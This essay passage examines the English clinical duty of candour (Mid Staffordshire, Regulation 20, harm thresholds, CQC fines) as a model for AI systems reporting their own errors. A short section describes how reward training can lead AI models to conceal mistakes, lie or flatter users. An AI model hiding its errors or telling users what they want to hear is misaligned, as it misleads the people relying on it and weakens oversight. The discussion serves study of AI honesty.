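# The statutory duty of candour about clinical errors as a model for AI self-reporting

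## What a duty to report one's own errors involves

A duty of candour is a duty to tell people about a harmful error that affected them, without waiting for them to ask. English law has placed such a duty on NHS hospitals since 2014 and on other care providers since 2015, and doctors and nurses owe a similar one under their professional codes. Some American hospitals do much the same under programmes of their own, which add an offer of compensation. A related question has now come up for artificial intelligence: AI systems make mistakes that the people relying on them often cannot see, and developers have begun to train systems to admit them. (Lawyers in the UK also use the phrase for a public authority's obligation to help the court reach the right result when somebody sues it. That is a separate doctrine.)

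An invented case shows the basic problem. A 78-year-old man is recovering in hospital from a hip operation. One evening a nurse gives him 10 milligrams of morphine instead of the 5 the doctor prescribed. His breathing slows overnight, the ward team moves him to a high-dependency unit, and he goes home four days late. He and his daughter assume that he was slow to recover from the operation. When the nurse checks the drug chart at the end of her shift, she sees that she gave the wrong dose.

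The patient will almost certainly never find out by himself. Complaints, requests for medical records and lawsuits all start with somebody who suspects that something went wrong, and he suspects nothing. The nurse has reasons not to tell him, since she may fear a disciplinary hearing, her colleagues' opinion of her and the conversation itself. The hospital has reasons too, including a possible negligence claim and bad publicity. If nobody tells him, he gets no apology and will never claim any compensation he is entitled to. And if his notes record only that he reacted badly to morphine, the next doctor may give him too little pain relief.

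The nurse can keep all this to herself without lying. If the daughter asks about the night, "His breathing slowed, so we moved him" is a true answer. A duty of candour goes further than a duty not to lie, because it obliges the person who knows to raise the subject. *Openness and honesty when things go wrong* (2015), joint guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, and the Nursing and Midwifery Council, requires a clinician to speak to the patient as soon as possible after realising that something has gone wrong. She does not have to wait for an investigation to finish. She should share everything she knows and believes to be true about what happened and why, and make clear what is still uncertain. The patient can decline the details and change his mind later.

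Telling the patient (disclosure) also differs from telling the institution (incident reporting). Suppose the nurse fills in the hospital's incident form, and the pharmacy responds by storing the two strengths of morphine on different shelves. Future patients are safer, but the man with the new hip still doesn't know about the error. If the nurse tells him but files no report, he learns the truth but the ampoules stay where they were. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, treats the two tasks as separate in its guidance for providers, *Regulation 20* (2022). Under this guidance, telling the patient does not replace any report the provider must make to the national incident systems, and a provider that cannot reach the patient must still report the incident and investigate it.

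Two duties apply to the morphine case in England, and they bind different parties. The nurse owes a professional duty as a registered individual, which her professional regulator oversees. The hospital owes an organisational duty under Regulation 20, which the CQC enforces against the hospital without judging individual clinicians. A frank talk between nurse and patient does not fulfil the hospital's duty, because an incident serious enough to trigger that duty also requires a set procedure. In practice, the two duties still depend on each other. A hospital can investigate, write letters and pay compensation, but it often learns of an error only because a member of staff speaks up. In the Professional Standards Authority's *A tale of two duties (of candour)*, a CQC author thought that many of the barriers to carrying out the two duties properly were common to both.

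Which events should trigger a duty to report depends on the definitions of terms such as "error" and "harm", which everyday speech does not clearly distinguish. Patient-safety researchers long used their terms almost as loosely. One survey found 17 definitions of "error" and 14 of "adverse event" in use. *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety* (Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues, 2009) set out a single vocabulary as part of a World Health Organization project. It defines an error as a failure to carry out a planned action as intended, or the use of an incorrect plan. Harm is impairment of the body's structure or function, or any ill effect arising from it, including suffering. Harm can occur without error, as when a correctly chosen drug lowers a patient's white-cell count, an effect nobody knew it could have. The paper also separates errors, which are unintentional, from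 violations, which are deliberate departures from a procedure or rule.

Errors that cause no harm need to be divided further, as Runciman and colleagues illustrate with a unit of blood. If somebody connects it to the wrong patient's drip but notices before the infusion starts, the event is a near miss, because it never reached the patient. If the blood runs in and happens to be compatible, it is a no-harm incident. If the blood is incompatible and the patient dies, it is a harmful incident. The General Medical Council uses "near miss" more broadly, for any incident that could have caused harm but did not, so its definition includes the compatible transfusion. Clinicians may use their own judgement about whether to tell the patient about a near miss, but they must disclose an incident that may still cause harm later. The specific procedure under the organisational duty does not cover near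 misses.

### Six questions about any duty of candour

Any duty of this kind has to settle six matters, whether it binds a nurse, a hospital or a software company.

1. **Who owes it?** The duty can fall on the individual who made the error, on the organisation, or on both. An individual usually knows sooner. An organisation has the means to investigate and to put things right, and it can also lean on the individual to keep quiet.

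2. **What triggers it?** The trigger may be an error, an injury, or a risk of injury above some level of severity. A low threshold produces a great many conversations about trifles, and a high one leaves people ignorant of things they would want to know. Fault makes an awkward trigger, because everyone would then argue about blame before anyone told the patient anything. The CQC avoids this by treating fault as irrelevant. Awareness matters as well. If the duty starts only when its holder becomes aware of an incident, the duty alone gives nobody a reason to go looking.

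3. **Who must be told?** The candidates are the person harmed (or the family, if the person has died or cannot make decisions), the employer, a regulator and the public. These audiences do not substitute for one another. When US mine operators had to start publishing their safety records in their financial reports, fewer miners got hurt, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of AI incidents and corporate disclosure. That is a real gain in safety, though a report of that kind need not tell an injured miner anything about his own accident.

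4. **What must the speaker say, and when?** An early account will have gaps, and a complete one may take months. The General Medical Council asks health professionals to tell the person that something has gone wrong, apologise, offer a remedy or support where possible, and explain the short-term and long-term effects. The University of Michigan's hospitals go further and offer money where the care was substandard.

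5. **What protection does the speaker get?** People who expect their own words to convict them will say little. In the UK an apology does not amount to an admission of legal liability, and NHS Resolution, the body that handles negligence claims against the health service, has promised never to refuse cover because somebody apologised. The General Medical Council adds that a panel judging a doctor's fitness to practise may treat an apology as evidence of insight. Some American states have apology laws, which keep certain expressions of sympathy or fault out of evidence.

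6. **What follows a breach?** The answer can be nothing at all, or a professional sanction, a fine, or a prosecution. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Duty of candour review* (2024) lists removal of a provider's registration among the CQC's powers. Catching a breach is harder than punishing one. A patient who never heard about the error does not know that anyone kept it from him, so he will not report the silence either.

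### What "AI self-reporting" can mean

Applying the same questions to AI requires a few technical terms. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, and it can then write answers, reports or computer code. An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a hospital's records system, that let it carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Fine-tuning is further training, usually on a much smaller set of examples, that changes how a trained model behaves. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, human raters or another program score the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. The developer trains the system, the operator (a hospital, say) deploys it, and the user works with it.

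Training can give a model something like the nurse's reasons for silence, even though it has no licence to lose and no colleagues to face. A rater who misses a mistake will score the answer as if it were correct, so an answer that hides the mistake can score higher than one that admits it. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, reinforcement learning may inadvertently teach a model to put reward ahead of its instructions, which can lead it to lie. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, describes a milder and very common form, sycophancy. Models trained on human ratings tend to affirm whatever the user already thinks, because raters reward affirmation.

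An AI agent could make an error like the morphine one. For example, a hospital uses an agent to prepare medication lists for patients going home, and a pharmacist works with it. The agent doubles a dose on one list, the pharmacist misses it, and the patient falls ill. Three statements might follow, and "AI self-reporting" could refer to any of them. Each can occur without the other two.

The agent might tell the pharmacist that the list it produced yesterday contains a wrong dose. This is AI self-reporting in the strict sense, a system's account of its own error or misconduct. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, by Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, describes something close to it. They fine-tuned GPT-5 Thinking to confess, on request, to any breach of its instructions or policies in its latest response. By the clinical definitions, this is narrower than candour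 in two respects. The model confesses when asked, so it has a duty to answer truthfully but not to volunteer. The confessions also cover departures from rules, which in patient-safety terms are closer to violations than to errors, so a model that follows every instruction and still gets the dose wrong may have nothing to confess.

The hospital might tell the patient, in which case the operator is making the disclosure. The patient never used the agent and may not know that it exists, so an error report on the pharmacist's screen does not reach him. *Whose Risks Count?* distinguishes AI actors, who can prevent incidents, from AI subjects, who bear the harm. The operator can only pass on what it knows, and knowledge of an AI system's behaviour tends to be scattered. *Update Opacity* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a hospital doctor follows a triage system's advice and sends an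 elderly patient for monitoring instead of full treatment, and the patient deteriorates. Four days earlier, a software update had changed how the system handled elderly patients. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the system arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change. The case concerns notice of an update rather than of an error, but it shows that in a chain of companies there may be no one person who, like the nurse with the drug chart, holds all the relevant facts.

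The developer might also tell a regulator that its agent has been doubling doses. This is incident reporting, the kind that legislators have taken up. *Whose Risks Count?* summarises the EU's AI Act as requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to market surveillance authorities, not to the public. A developer could fully meet that obligation while the patient still believed that his illness had come back.

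No published proposal seems to use the clinical duty as a model for AI. The closest one draws on fiduciary law instead. Lange argues that developers of AI assistants owe fiduciary duties to long-term users, as a trustee does to a beneficiary, and that these include a "duty of candour". Developers would have to tell users the material facts they need to protect their interests, both at the outset and whenever the system changes, for example through a new model version or a revised persona. This duty mainly concerns changes that a developer chooses to make, whereas the clinical duty concerns things that went wrong. Developers would also owe it only to users, so it would not cover the patient with the wrong medication list. However, Lange's proposal is stricter than English healthcare law about awareness, because a developer would breach an accompanying duty of care if it could have detected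 a pattern of harm among its users but failed to look.

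## The English duty of candour after Mid Staffordshire

Between 2005 and 2009, many patients at Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands received appalling care. Nurses left some of them lying in their own urine. Julie Bailey, whose mother died there in 2007, founded a campaign group called Cure the NHS. The Healthcare Commission, which then regulated hospitals, started an investigation in 2008 because death rates among emergency patients looked high. It published a severely critical report in March 2009. Newspapers wrote that poor care had killed between 400 and 1,200 people. Robert Francis, the barrister who chaired two later inquiries, concluded that the mortality statistics could not support any particular number.

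Francis's second inquiry examined why the regulators and health authorities around the hospital had not stepped in. The report of the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013) makes 290 recommendations. It includes a long chapter on what the trust, the public body that ran the hospital, did not disclose.

The clearest case is that of John Moore-Robinson, who came to the emergency department in April 2006 after a mountain-bike accident. A junior doctor sent him home with painkillers, but he had a ruptured spleen and died the next day at another hospital. The coroner, who investigates such deaths, asked the trust for a report. The emergency consultant who wrote it could not find enough evidence that the junior doctor had examined the patient's abdomen thoroughly, and he thought a proper assessment might have prevented the death. The trust's head of legal services asked him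 to remove that opinion, writing that it might add to the family's distress and that she did not want to see it quoted in the press. He removed it, but the trust's lawyers sent the coroner neither version. The family sued and settled for a small sum. They learned of the report only when they took part in Francis's first inquiry.

Francis accepted that the lawyers had acted in good faith, but he rejected each of their reasons. One was the family's distress, but Moore-Robinson's mother told him that discovering the edit had distressed her more than the opinion would have done. He also found that many families learned of a relative's hospital-acquired infection only from the death certificate. The trust's leaders had assured outside bodies that an independent firm had found the trust's death rate to be low, when the firm had produced no such report. Francis put that down to carelessness. He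 thought deliberate dishonesty explained very few failures of candour across the NHS, and that most came from people's natural reaction to criticism and from institutions' wish to present their performance in the best light. If he was right, a rule against lying would have changed little at Stafford.

### The law before 2014

The trust's lawyers had argued that it had no legal duty to volunteer the consultant's report to the coroner, and Francis agreed. There was no clear legal duty to volunteer such information to patients either. Lord Donaldson, one of England's most senior judges, had questioned this in 1985. He noted that a patient about to have a blood transfusion can ask what it involves and expect a straight answer. If staff then accidentally gave the patient air as well as blood, he saw no reason why the duty to answer should lapse once the treatment was over. Two years later he went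 further and said that professionals owed a "duty of candour", but neither remark bound other courts.

Robbie Powell died in 1990, aged ten, after doctors failed to diagnose his illness. His parents alleged that the doctors had covered this up and falsified his records. The Court of Appeal ruled against them in 1997, and one judge said that a free-standing duty of candour would be "a startling expansion of the law of tort" (the law that covers negligence claims, among others). The family then argued at the European Court of Human Rights that bereaved parents have a right to a truthful account. That court rejected the claim in 2000, mainly because the parents had already settled a negligence case, without deciding whether such a right exists.

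The charity Action against Medical Accidents joined the family in campaigning for a statute called "Robbie's law". Its chief executive pointed out to Francis that hospitals already had to report incidents to a national database but had no legal obligation to tell the patient. In 2003 the government's Chief Medical Officer, Liam Donaldson, had proposed a statutory duty, together with protection from discipline for most staff who reported errors. But in 2011 a House of Commons committee questioned whether a statute would change the culture, and the NHS's medical director wondered what it would add to existing guidance. The government wrote the duty into NHS contracts instead. According to the law firm Bevan Brittan (2015), the contractual duty took effect on 1 April 2013.

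Francis thought a contract was too weak. He recommended that the law require any healthcare provider to inform a patient when it believed or suspected that its treatment had caused death or serious injury. Doctors and nurses would have to report such suspicions to their employer. Informing the patient would not in itself be evidence of liability, and a patient whose provider stayed silent would be entitled to a remedy. He also proposed criminal offences for individuals who obstructed the duty or misled patients. The duty would not cover near misses. The charity wanted them included, but Francis thought that telling patients about them would often confuse and upset people for no benefit.

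### Where to set the threshold

Francis's report was inconsistent about how serious harm had to be for the proposed duty to apply. Its discussion refers to "injury", but its numbered recommendation refers to "death or serious injury". The government asked David Dalton, who ran Salford Royal Hospital, and Norman Williams, president of the Royal College of Surgeons, whether the duty should also cover moderate harm. *Building a culture of candour* (Dalton and Williams, 2014) started from the grades of harm that NHS staff already used to report incidents to the national database.

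| Grade | Meaning | Reports per year (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| No harm | Staff prevented the harm, or the incident ran its course and did none | 900,000 |
| Low | Extra observation or minor treatment | 335,000 |
| Moderate | Significant but not permanent harm, with a moderate increase in treatment | 85,000 |
| Severe | Permanent harm | 7,500 |
| Death | Death resulting directly from the incident | 3,500 |

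A duty limited to death and severe harm would have covered about 11,000 reported incidents a year. Adding moderate harm would have raised the figure to 96,000, and adding low harm would have raised it to 431,000. The true numbers were higher, because most studies had found that reporting systems picked up only 7 to 15% of the incidents that a review of patients' records revealed.

Dalton and Williams recommended including moderate harm in the duty. The line between moderate and severe harm depends on whether the harm is permanent, and they thought this made little sense to patients, since an injury that heals can still keep somebody off work for a long time. They also expected less paperwork if hospitals did not have to keep deciding whether harm was moderate or severe.

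Some witnesses wanted the duty to cover all harm, as the professional duty of doctors and nurses does. This would give hospitals a strong reason to support staff in admitting small errors as well as large ones. Dalton and Williams accepted that the argument had merit but rejected it, because a breach of the organisational duty would bring in the regulator, and they wanted a proportionate response. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors against claims and complaints, also opposed a broad definition. In its MPS comments on the review, it warned that judgements about lower levels of harm are subjective and would spread confusion and fear among professionals. That is a fair point about minor injuries, but any threshold requires some subjective judgement. With the threshold at moderate harm, staff must still judge whether an injury was "significant".

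Parliament had meanwhile required ministers, under section 81 of the *Care Act 2014*, to include a duty of candour in the regulations for registered care providers. Ministers put the details into *The Health and Social Care Act 2008 (Regulated Activities) Regulations 2014*, where the duty appears as Regulation 20. The duty came into force for NHS trusts on 27 November 2014 and for all other registered providers on 1 April 2015.

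### What counts as a notifiable safety incident

Regulation 20 begins with a general duty to be open and transparent with patients about their care, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The set procedure applies only to a notifiable safety incident, which must be unintended or unexpected, happen during care that the CQC regulates, and, in the reasonable opinion of a healthcare professional, reach a certain level of harm.

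The first criterion has caused enough trouble that the CQC rewrote its guidance on it in 2022. Something in the care itself must be unintended or unexpected, and a bad outcome alone is not enough. In one of the CQC's examples, an elderly woman has a large stroke during heart surgery and dies. The operation went exactly to plan, so her death is not a notifiable safety incident. In another, a dentist wears latex gloves to examine a child whose latex allergy nobody knew about, and the child needs hospital treatment for a severe reaction. The CQC counts this as notifiable, although the dentist did nothing wrong. The two answers are hard to reconcile, because the dentist's examination also went to plan until the child reacted. Stroke is a known risk of heart surgery and the allergy was unknown, which might explain the difference, but the CQC also says that known complications can sometimes qualify.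 Much therefore depends on the judgement of the professionals involved.

The level of harm depends on who provided the care. For an NHS trust, the incident must have caused, or be capable of causing, one of the following:

- death, as a direct result of the incident and not of the illness
- severe harm, meaning a permanent loss of function
- moderate harm, meaning significant but temporary harm that also requires a moderate increase in treatment, such as a longer stay or a move to intensive care
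- psychological harm lasting at least 28 days

According to the CQC, the words "could result in" are there for harm that has not shown itself yet, not for near misses.

Every other provider, including GPs, dentists, care homes and private hospitals, works from a different list. It covers death, an impairment lasting at least 28 days, a change to the structure of the body, 28 days of pain or psychological harm, a shortened life, and injuries that need treatment to prevent any of these. Dalton and Williams had proposed a single category of "significant harm" for everybody. The government kept two lists so that each would match the reports its providers were already making. This produces some odd results. If a clinician's slip leaves a patient in pain for five weeks, with no extra treatment and no lasting damage, a private clinic must go through the whole procedure, but an NHS hospital need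 not, because prolonged pain is not on its list and moderate harm requires an increase in treatment.

### The morphine case under Regulation 20

In the previous section's invented case, a 78-year-old man in an NHS hospital received 10 milligrams of morphine instead of 5. The error meets all three criteria. Nobody intended the double dose, and he received it during regulated treatment. His move to the high-dependency unit and his four extra days in hospital both count as a moderate increase in treatment, and a doctor could reasonably regard a night of dangerously slow breathing as significant harm, though not permanent.

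The hospital's obligations start when it becomes aware of the incident, in this case the next morning, after the nurse has filled in an incident form. It must then act "as soon as reasonably practicable", but the regulation sets no deadline in days. At least one representative has to speak to the patient in person. Suppose the consultant and the ward manager sit down with him that afternoon. They tell him everything the hospital knows so far: he received twice the prescribed dose, his breathing slowed, and the team moved him so that staff could watch him closely. They do not yet know why the nurse picked up the wrong ampoule. They explain what further enquiries they think appropriate, perhaps a pharmacist's review of how the ward stores its morphine, and they apologise. The hospital must also give him reasonable support, which the regulation does not define but which could include a named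 person to ring with questions. It must keep a written record of the conversation securely.

The hospital then sends him a letter that repeats the facts and the apology and describes the enquiries. When the pharmacist finishes the review six weeks later, the hospital has to send him the results in writing, and it keeps copies of all the correspondence.

His daughter has no right of her own to any of this. The hospital deals with someone else only if the patient has died, lacks the capacity to decide or is a child too young to do so, and that person must be lawfully acting on the patient's behalf. If he refuses to speak to the consultant, the hospital no longer has to notify, support or write to him, and only has to record its attempts to reach him.

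In a second case, the nurse gives the same wrong dose, but the patient's breathing slows only a little. She checks on him more often during the night, and he goes home on the planned day. Extra observation counts as low harm, so the procedure does not apply. The nurse still owes him an explanation under her professional code, and the hospital still has its general duty of openness. But the hospital does not have to arrange the meeting, send the letter or tell him what the pharmacist found.

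### Why an apology is not an admission

A patient who sues for negligence has to prove that the care fell below a reasonable standard and that this caused the injury, and saying sorry proves neither. Regulation 20 defines an apology as an expression of sorrow or regret about the incident, so a hospital can apologise sincerely while still disputing that anybody was at fault. Section 2 of the Compensation Act 2006 already provided that an apology does not "of itself" amount to an admission of negligence or breach of statutory duty.

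The explanation that comes with the apology has no such protection. When the consultant says that the nurse gave twice the prescribed dose, the patient's lawyer can use that statement in court. Dalton and Williams noted that this discourages candour, and they encouraged the government to consider limiting the use of such explanations as evidence, as Canada, Australia, Denmark and parts of the United States had done. Francis had found the same weakness in the 2009 guidance from the NHS's own indemnity body, which told staff that they could safely apologise and give facts as long as they did not admit liability. Francis replied that facts and opinions are hard to separate in medicine, and that an apology may mean little unless somebody also acknowledges that something happened which should not have. He wanted the statute itself to say that candid information was not evidence of liability, but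 Regulation 20 contains no such clause.

A patient who is told about a double dose gains less from the evidence in the explanation than from learning that there is something to sue about. The drug chart already shows the double dose, and a patient who sues can obtain the chart.

### The six questions answered for England

1. **Who owes it?** The duty falls on the registered provider and its registered manager. Regulation 20 does not include the individual duty to report to an employer that Francis wanted. If a hospital discovers an incident that happened in, say, a care home, it must inform the care home and be open with the patient, but the care home has to carry out the procedure.

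2. **What triggers it?** A provider has to become aware of an incident that meets the three criteria. The patient's own opinion of the harm does not count as a trigger. Dalton and Williams liked an Australian scheme under which patients can request the fuller procedure, but they thought it would be difficult to copy in a law backed by sanctions. Incidents that come to light years later, in a review of old cases, are covered if they happened after the duty came into force.

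3. **Who must be told?** The patient, or someone lawfully acting for him. Reports to regulators and national databases come under other rules.

4. **What must the speaker say, and when?** The provider must give all the facts it knows at the time, and the results of its enquiries later. It does not have to offer compensation or mention that the patient may have a claim.

5. **What protection does the speaker get?** The law protects the apology. It does not protect the explanation, and nothing in Regulation 20 shields the nurse from her employer or her professional regulator. The exemption from discipline that Liam Donaldson proposed in 2003 did not make it into the regulation.

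6. **What follows a breach?** It is a criminal offence for a provider not to notify the patient, or to give a notification that lacks any of the required parts. The CQC can prosecute, and the maximum fine is £2,500. Failing to send the follow-up letter is a breach of the regulation but not an offence. Patients get no remedy of their own. Francis had recommended one, but Dalton and Williams advised against it because they feared that it would cause a great deal of extra litigation and draw attention away from safety.

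## What the English duty has achieved

Nobody knows whether harmed patients in England are more likely to be told the truth now than before the duty took effect for NHS trusts in 2014. No published study seems to have compared how often hospitals told patients about harmful errors before and after the law. The available evidence, most of it unfavourable, consists of a government survey of opinion, a short list of fines, and the findings of people who investigate complaints and scandals.

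### Why the effect is hard to measure

A proper test would start with patients' records from before and after the duty took effect. Reviewers would pick out the incidents serious enough to trigger the duty and check whether anybody had told the patient. Counting incident reports or candour letters is no substitute, because a hospital that becomes more open will record more incidents and may look worse. Complaints about individual clinicians present the same difficulty. The Professional Standards Authority oversees the ten bodies that regulate health professionals. Its *Response to Department of Health and Social Care call for evidence* (2024) noted an apparent rise in cases involving a lack of candour, but added that the rise might only reflect changes in how those regulators work.

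Even with a careful comparison, it would be hard to separate the effects of the statutory duty from those of other changes made around the same time. The Francis report came out in 2013, the contractual duty took effect the same year, and new professional guidance followed in 2015. The statutory duty also took effect in every NHS trust on the same day, so there were no English trusts without it to use as a comparison. Scotland and Wales introduced their duties later. The law firm HCR Law dates the Scottish duty to 2016, with further regulations in 2018, and the Welsh one to April 2023. *Duties of Candour in Healthcare*, a legal analysis of the English rules, suggested monitoring the effects of the different national duties. Researchers could have compared English and Scottish hospitals in the years when only England had a duty, but nobody appears to have done so.

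The most recent research comes from the Australian state of Victoria, which has a similar law. *Benefits and challenges of implementing statutory duty of candour in Victoria, Australia* (Harrison, Adams and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects on staff and services in the law's first two years, and calls the impact of such duties understudied. *Patient and Family Perspectives on Statutory Duty of Candour* (Adams, Bowditch and colleagues, 2026) examines the experience of patients and families, and still describes the evidence as limited. Studies of this kind can show how people experience a duty of candour, but not how many patients would have been told nothing without it.

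### The 2024 call for evidence

The largest collection of opinion on the English duty is the Department of Health and Social Care's *Findings of the call for evidence on the statutory duty of candour* (2024). Between April and June 2024, anyone could answer the department's online questionnaire. The department received 261 responses, 12 of them to a simplified version. Respondents could agree or disagree with statements about the duty and explain their answers.

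Only 23% of respondents agreed that providers correctly comply with the duty when a notifiable safety incident occurs. Opinion on this and two related statements differed widely between groups.

| Group (number of responses) | Providers comply correctly | Providers categorise incidents correctly | Providers engage meaningfully and compassionately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health or care professionals (94) | 39% | 31% | 38% |
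| Organisations (54) | 31% | 30% | 33% |
| Individuals giving personal views (34) | 16% | 16% | 15% |
| Patients and service users (48) | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Family members and carers (31) | 0% | 7% | 3% |

These figures come from people who chose to take part, and the department warned that its findings could not be generalised beyond them. It estimated that the NHS had 600 million contacts with patients in 2023 to 2024. A patient who got a prompt explanation and a sincere apology has little reason to fill in a government questionnaire about it. The survey also missed patients who never learned of an error, the people whom the duty had failed most completely. The overall figure depends heavily on who replied. If the five groups had been the same size and had given the same answers, it would have been 18%.

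Some respondents may have been judging the wrong duty. The department thought many of them did not know the organisational duty was distinct from the professional one, so a complaint about compliance might concern an individual doctor's behaviour. Others said they had heard of the exercise only on 20 May, when the Infected Blood Inquiry published a report criticising a lack of candour. The main questionnaire closed about a week later.

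The answers from professionals are harder to discount, since they had less reason to be hostile. Fewer than half of them thought that providers complied correctly, although only 26% disagreed and 30% neither agreed nor disagreed. Almost ten years after the duty began, 53% did not believe that staff knew and understood the requirements. Across all groups, 40% thought the duty's purpose was clear and well understood.

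### Incidents that never trigger the duty

Respondents' written comments describe two main ways the duty fails. In one, the provider never classifies the incident as notifiable, so none of the later steps happen.

The man who received a double dose of morphine spent four extra days in hospital. If the ward manager attributes those days to slow recovery from the hip operation, or grades the harm as low because he went home well, the hospital will not arrange the meeting or write the letter. Its records will not show a missed deadline either, because no deadline started to run.

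Many such mistakes may be honest. Only 25% of professionals thought the harm thresholds clear or well understood. Some respondents could not tell whether "unintended or unexpected" referred to the treatment or to its outcome, the same confusion that led the CQC to rewrite its guidance in 2022. Others pointed out that the clinician who has to judge the harm may have seen only part of the patient's treatment. Staff may also have to grade one injury twice by different rules, because the newer national system for recording incidents, Learn from Patient Safety Events, grades harm differently from Regulation 20. One organisation wrote that incidents were often wrongly categorised at first and that its candour lead and patient safety team had to help correct them. That safeguard works, but it depends on somebody sending the incident to the specialists.

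Other respondents did not think these mistakes were honest, and alleged that staff had covered up incidents and falsified notes. The department collected these accounts but did not investigate them, so they show that some respondents suspect dishonesty but not how often the suspicion is justified.

Professionals were more critical of how providers classify incidents than of how they handle them afterwards. Some 40% disagreed that providers categorise incidents correctly, while 26% disagreed that providers comply with the duty once an incident counts as notifiable. Organisations were more critical of compliance (35%) than of classification (19%). The sample is too small to settle which group is right, but if the professionals are, stricter enforcement of the meeting and the letter would leave much of the problem unsolved.

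### Letters that satisfy the rule

The other failure occurs after the provider has recognised the incident. Respondents described a "tick-box exercise" in which staff went through the required steps without compassion and sent letters that used standard templates and wording. A letter to the morphine patient could give the date, the dose, an apology and a promise to send him the results of the pharmacist's review, all of which are required, and still leave him wondering whether the overdose had done him any lasting damage.

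This may explain part of the gap between professionals and patients. Staff can see that the hospital held the meeting and sent the letter on time, while the patient judges whether he now understands what happened, so both may be right about the same case. Among patients, 94% disagreed that providers engage meaningfully and compassionately with those affected, compared with 27% of professionals. But many complaints went well beyond tone. One relative wrote that eight months after their father's death, the family still lacked a basic sequence of events and did not know who had been looking after him that night.

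*Duties of Candour in Healthcare* criticises the drafting of Regulation 20, which has nine clauses, for translating honesty "into legal complexity". A regulator can check from the file whether a letter exists and contains an apology, but not whether the consultant meant it. Staff who apologise in person but never follow up in writing break the rule, yet they may serve the patient better than a flawless template letter would. Some respondents said that the quality of the conversation sometimes mattered more than strict compliance with each step. Others warned that patients can see the procedure as the hospital's attempt to protect itself.

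The written requirements still have a purpose, and it would be a mistake to drop the letter because some letters are bad. A patient in shock may remember little of a bedside conversation, and a family that later disputes the hospital's account will need it in writing.

### Fines and prosecutions

The CQC can issue a fixed penalty notice instead of prosecuting a breach if it thinks a smaller sanction would be more proportionate. In its announcements, the CQC names six providers it punished between 2019 and 2021.

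| Date | Provider | Sanction | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Bradford Teaching Hospitals | 1 fixed penalty | £1,250 |
| October 2019 | Royal Cornwall Hospitals | 13 fixed penalties | £16,250 |
| September 2020 | University Hospitals Plymouth | Prosecution | £1,600 |
| April 2021 | Spire Healthcare | Prosecution | £5,000 |
| 2021 | Doncaster and Bassetlaw Teaching Hospitals | 2 fixed penalties | £2,500 |
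| October 2021 | West Suffolk | 2 fixed penalties | £2,500 |

The first of these penalties came more than four years after the duty took effect. According to the Care Quality Commission's *Bradford Teaching Hospitals fined for failure to comply with Duty of Candour* (2019), a baby came to Bradford Royal Infirmary in July 2016, and staff were slow to diagnose his condition and missed chances to admit him. The trust recorded this as a notifiable safety incident but did not tell the family or apologise until October.

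The Royal Cornwall penalties covered seven incidents in 2016 and 2017, including medication errors and delayed diagnoses. The CQC found them during a routine review of the trust's own investigations into serious incidents, as it explained in *Trust fined for failures in complying with Duty of Candour regulation* (2019).

The Plymouth case was the first to reach court. Elsie Woodfield, 91, suffered a perforated oesophagus during an endoscopy in December 2017, then collapsed on the ward and died. The trust admitted that it had neither properly explained to her family what had happened nor apologised within a reasonable time. It had to pay £12,565, including costs and a surcharge (Care Quality Commission, 2020).

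Spire, a private hospital company, was the first independent provider that the CQC prosecuted under the duty. Four patients of one surgeon at its Leeds hospital had suffered prolonged pain and needed further operations. An independent surgeon reviewed their cases in May and June 2018, but Spire did not write to them until November. Spire had to pay £20,104.36 in total, including a £5,000 fine (Care Quality Commission, 2021). The fine is above the £2,500 maximum for a single offence, presumably because the case involved several.

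The last two trusts in the table each failed a family after a patient died following complications in childbirth. In the Doncaster case, the patient died in July 2018, and the Care Quality Commission (CQC) found that the family received no formal apology until early 2021. In the other case, the patient died in October 2018, and the CQC's announcement, *West Suffolk NHS Foundation Trust fined...* (2021), describes a "significant delay". The CQC said that the fine did not reflect the value of the life lost, but was the most it could impose.

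The announcements add up to 18 fixed penalties worth £22,500. Through a freedom of information request, HCR Law obtained a count of 17 penalties worth £21,250 from 2019 to 2022, and the same two prosecutions. There may have been a later penalty. *Family 'devastated' at fine issued to neglect hospital*, a summary of news coverage, describes a £1,250 penalty in December 2025 for Kettering General Hospital, over its lack of candour after a 13-year-old girl died in 2022.

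These numbers are very small compared with the number of harmful incidents. Before the duty began, NHS staff were reporting about 96,000 incidents a year that caused moderate harm, severe harm or death. Not all of them would have been notifiable, but reporting systems also missed most incidents, so the figure is a reasonable rough guide. At that rate, trusts would have reported about 770,000 in the duty's first eight years. The penalties and prosecutions that the CQC announced for that period concern 11 incidents at NHS trusts. If trusts had failed to tell the patient in only 1% of the reported cases, they would have committed about 7,700 breaches, and the CQC would have punished roughly one in 700.

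The fines for breaching the duty are also small, so on their own they give trusts little reason to comply. In *NHS Trusts* (2025), a written answer to Parliament, the health minister Zubir Ahmed listed all 19 fines that courts had imposed on NHS trusts since 2020 after CQC prosecutions. Plymouth's £1,600 was the lowest. The other 18 ran from £60,000 to more than £2.5 million, far above the maximum for breaching the duty of candour, so they must have been for other offences.

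How the CQC learns of a breach may matter more than the size of the fine. Bradford had itself recorded the incident as notifiable, the Cornish cases came from the trust's own investigation files, and Spire had reviewed the surgeon's work before it wrote to his patients. Each provider had left records, and the CQC punished it for telling people late. A hospital that never identifies an incident leaves much less evidence to find. Delay can also prevent a prosecution, because the CQC must start one within three years of the offence, according to its page on *Prosecutions*. Woodfield's case came to court two years and nine months after her endoscopy.

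In the call for evidence, 52% of respondents thought that the CQC's regulation and enforcement had been inadequate. Many said they had seen little or no sign of enforcement, though some acknowledged that the CQC might be taking action without publicising it. Others objected that it announces some inspections in advance.

### What complaints and inquiries found

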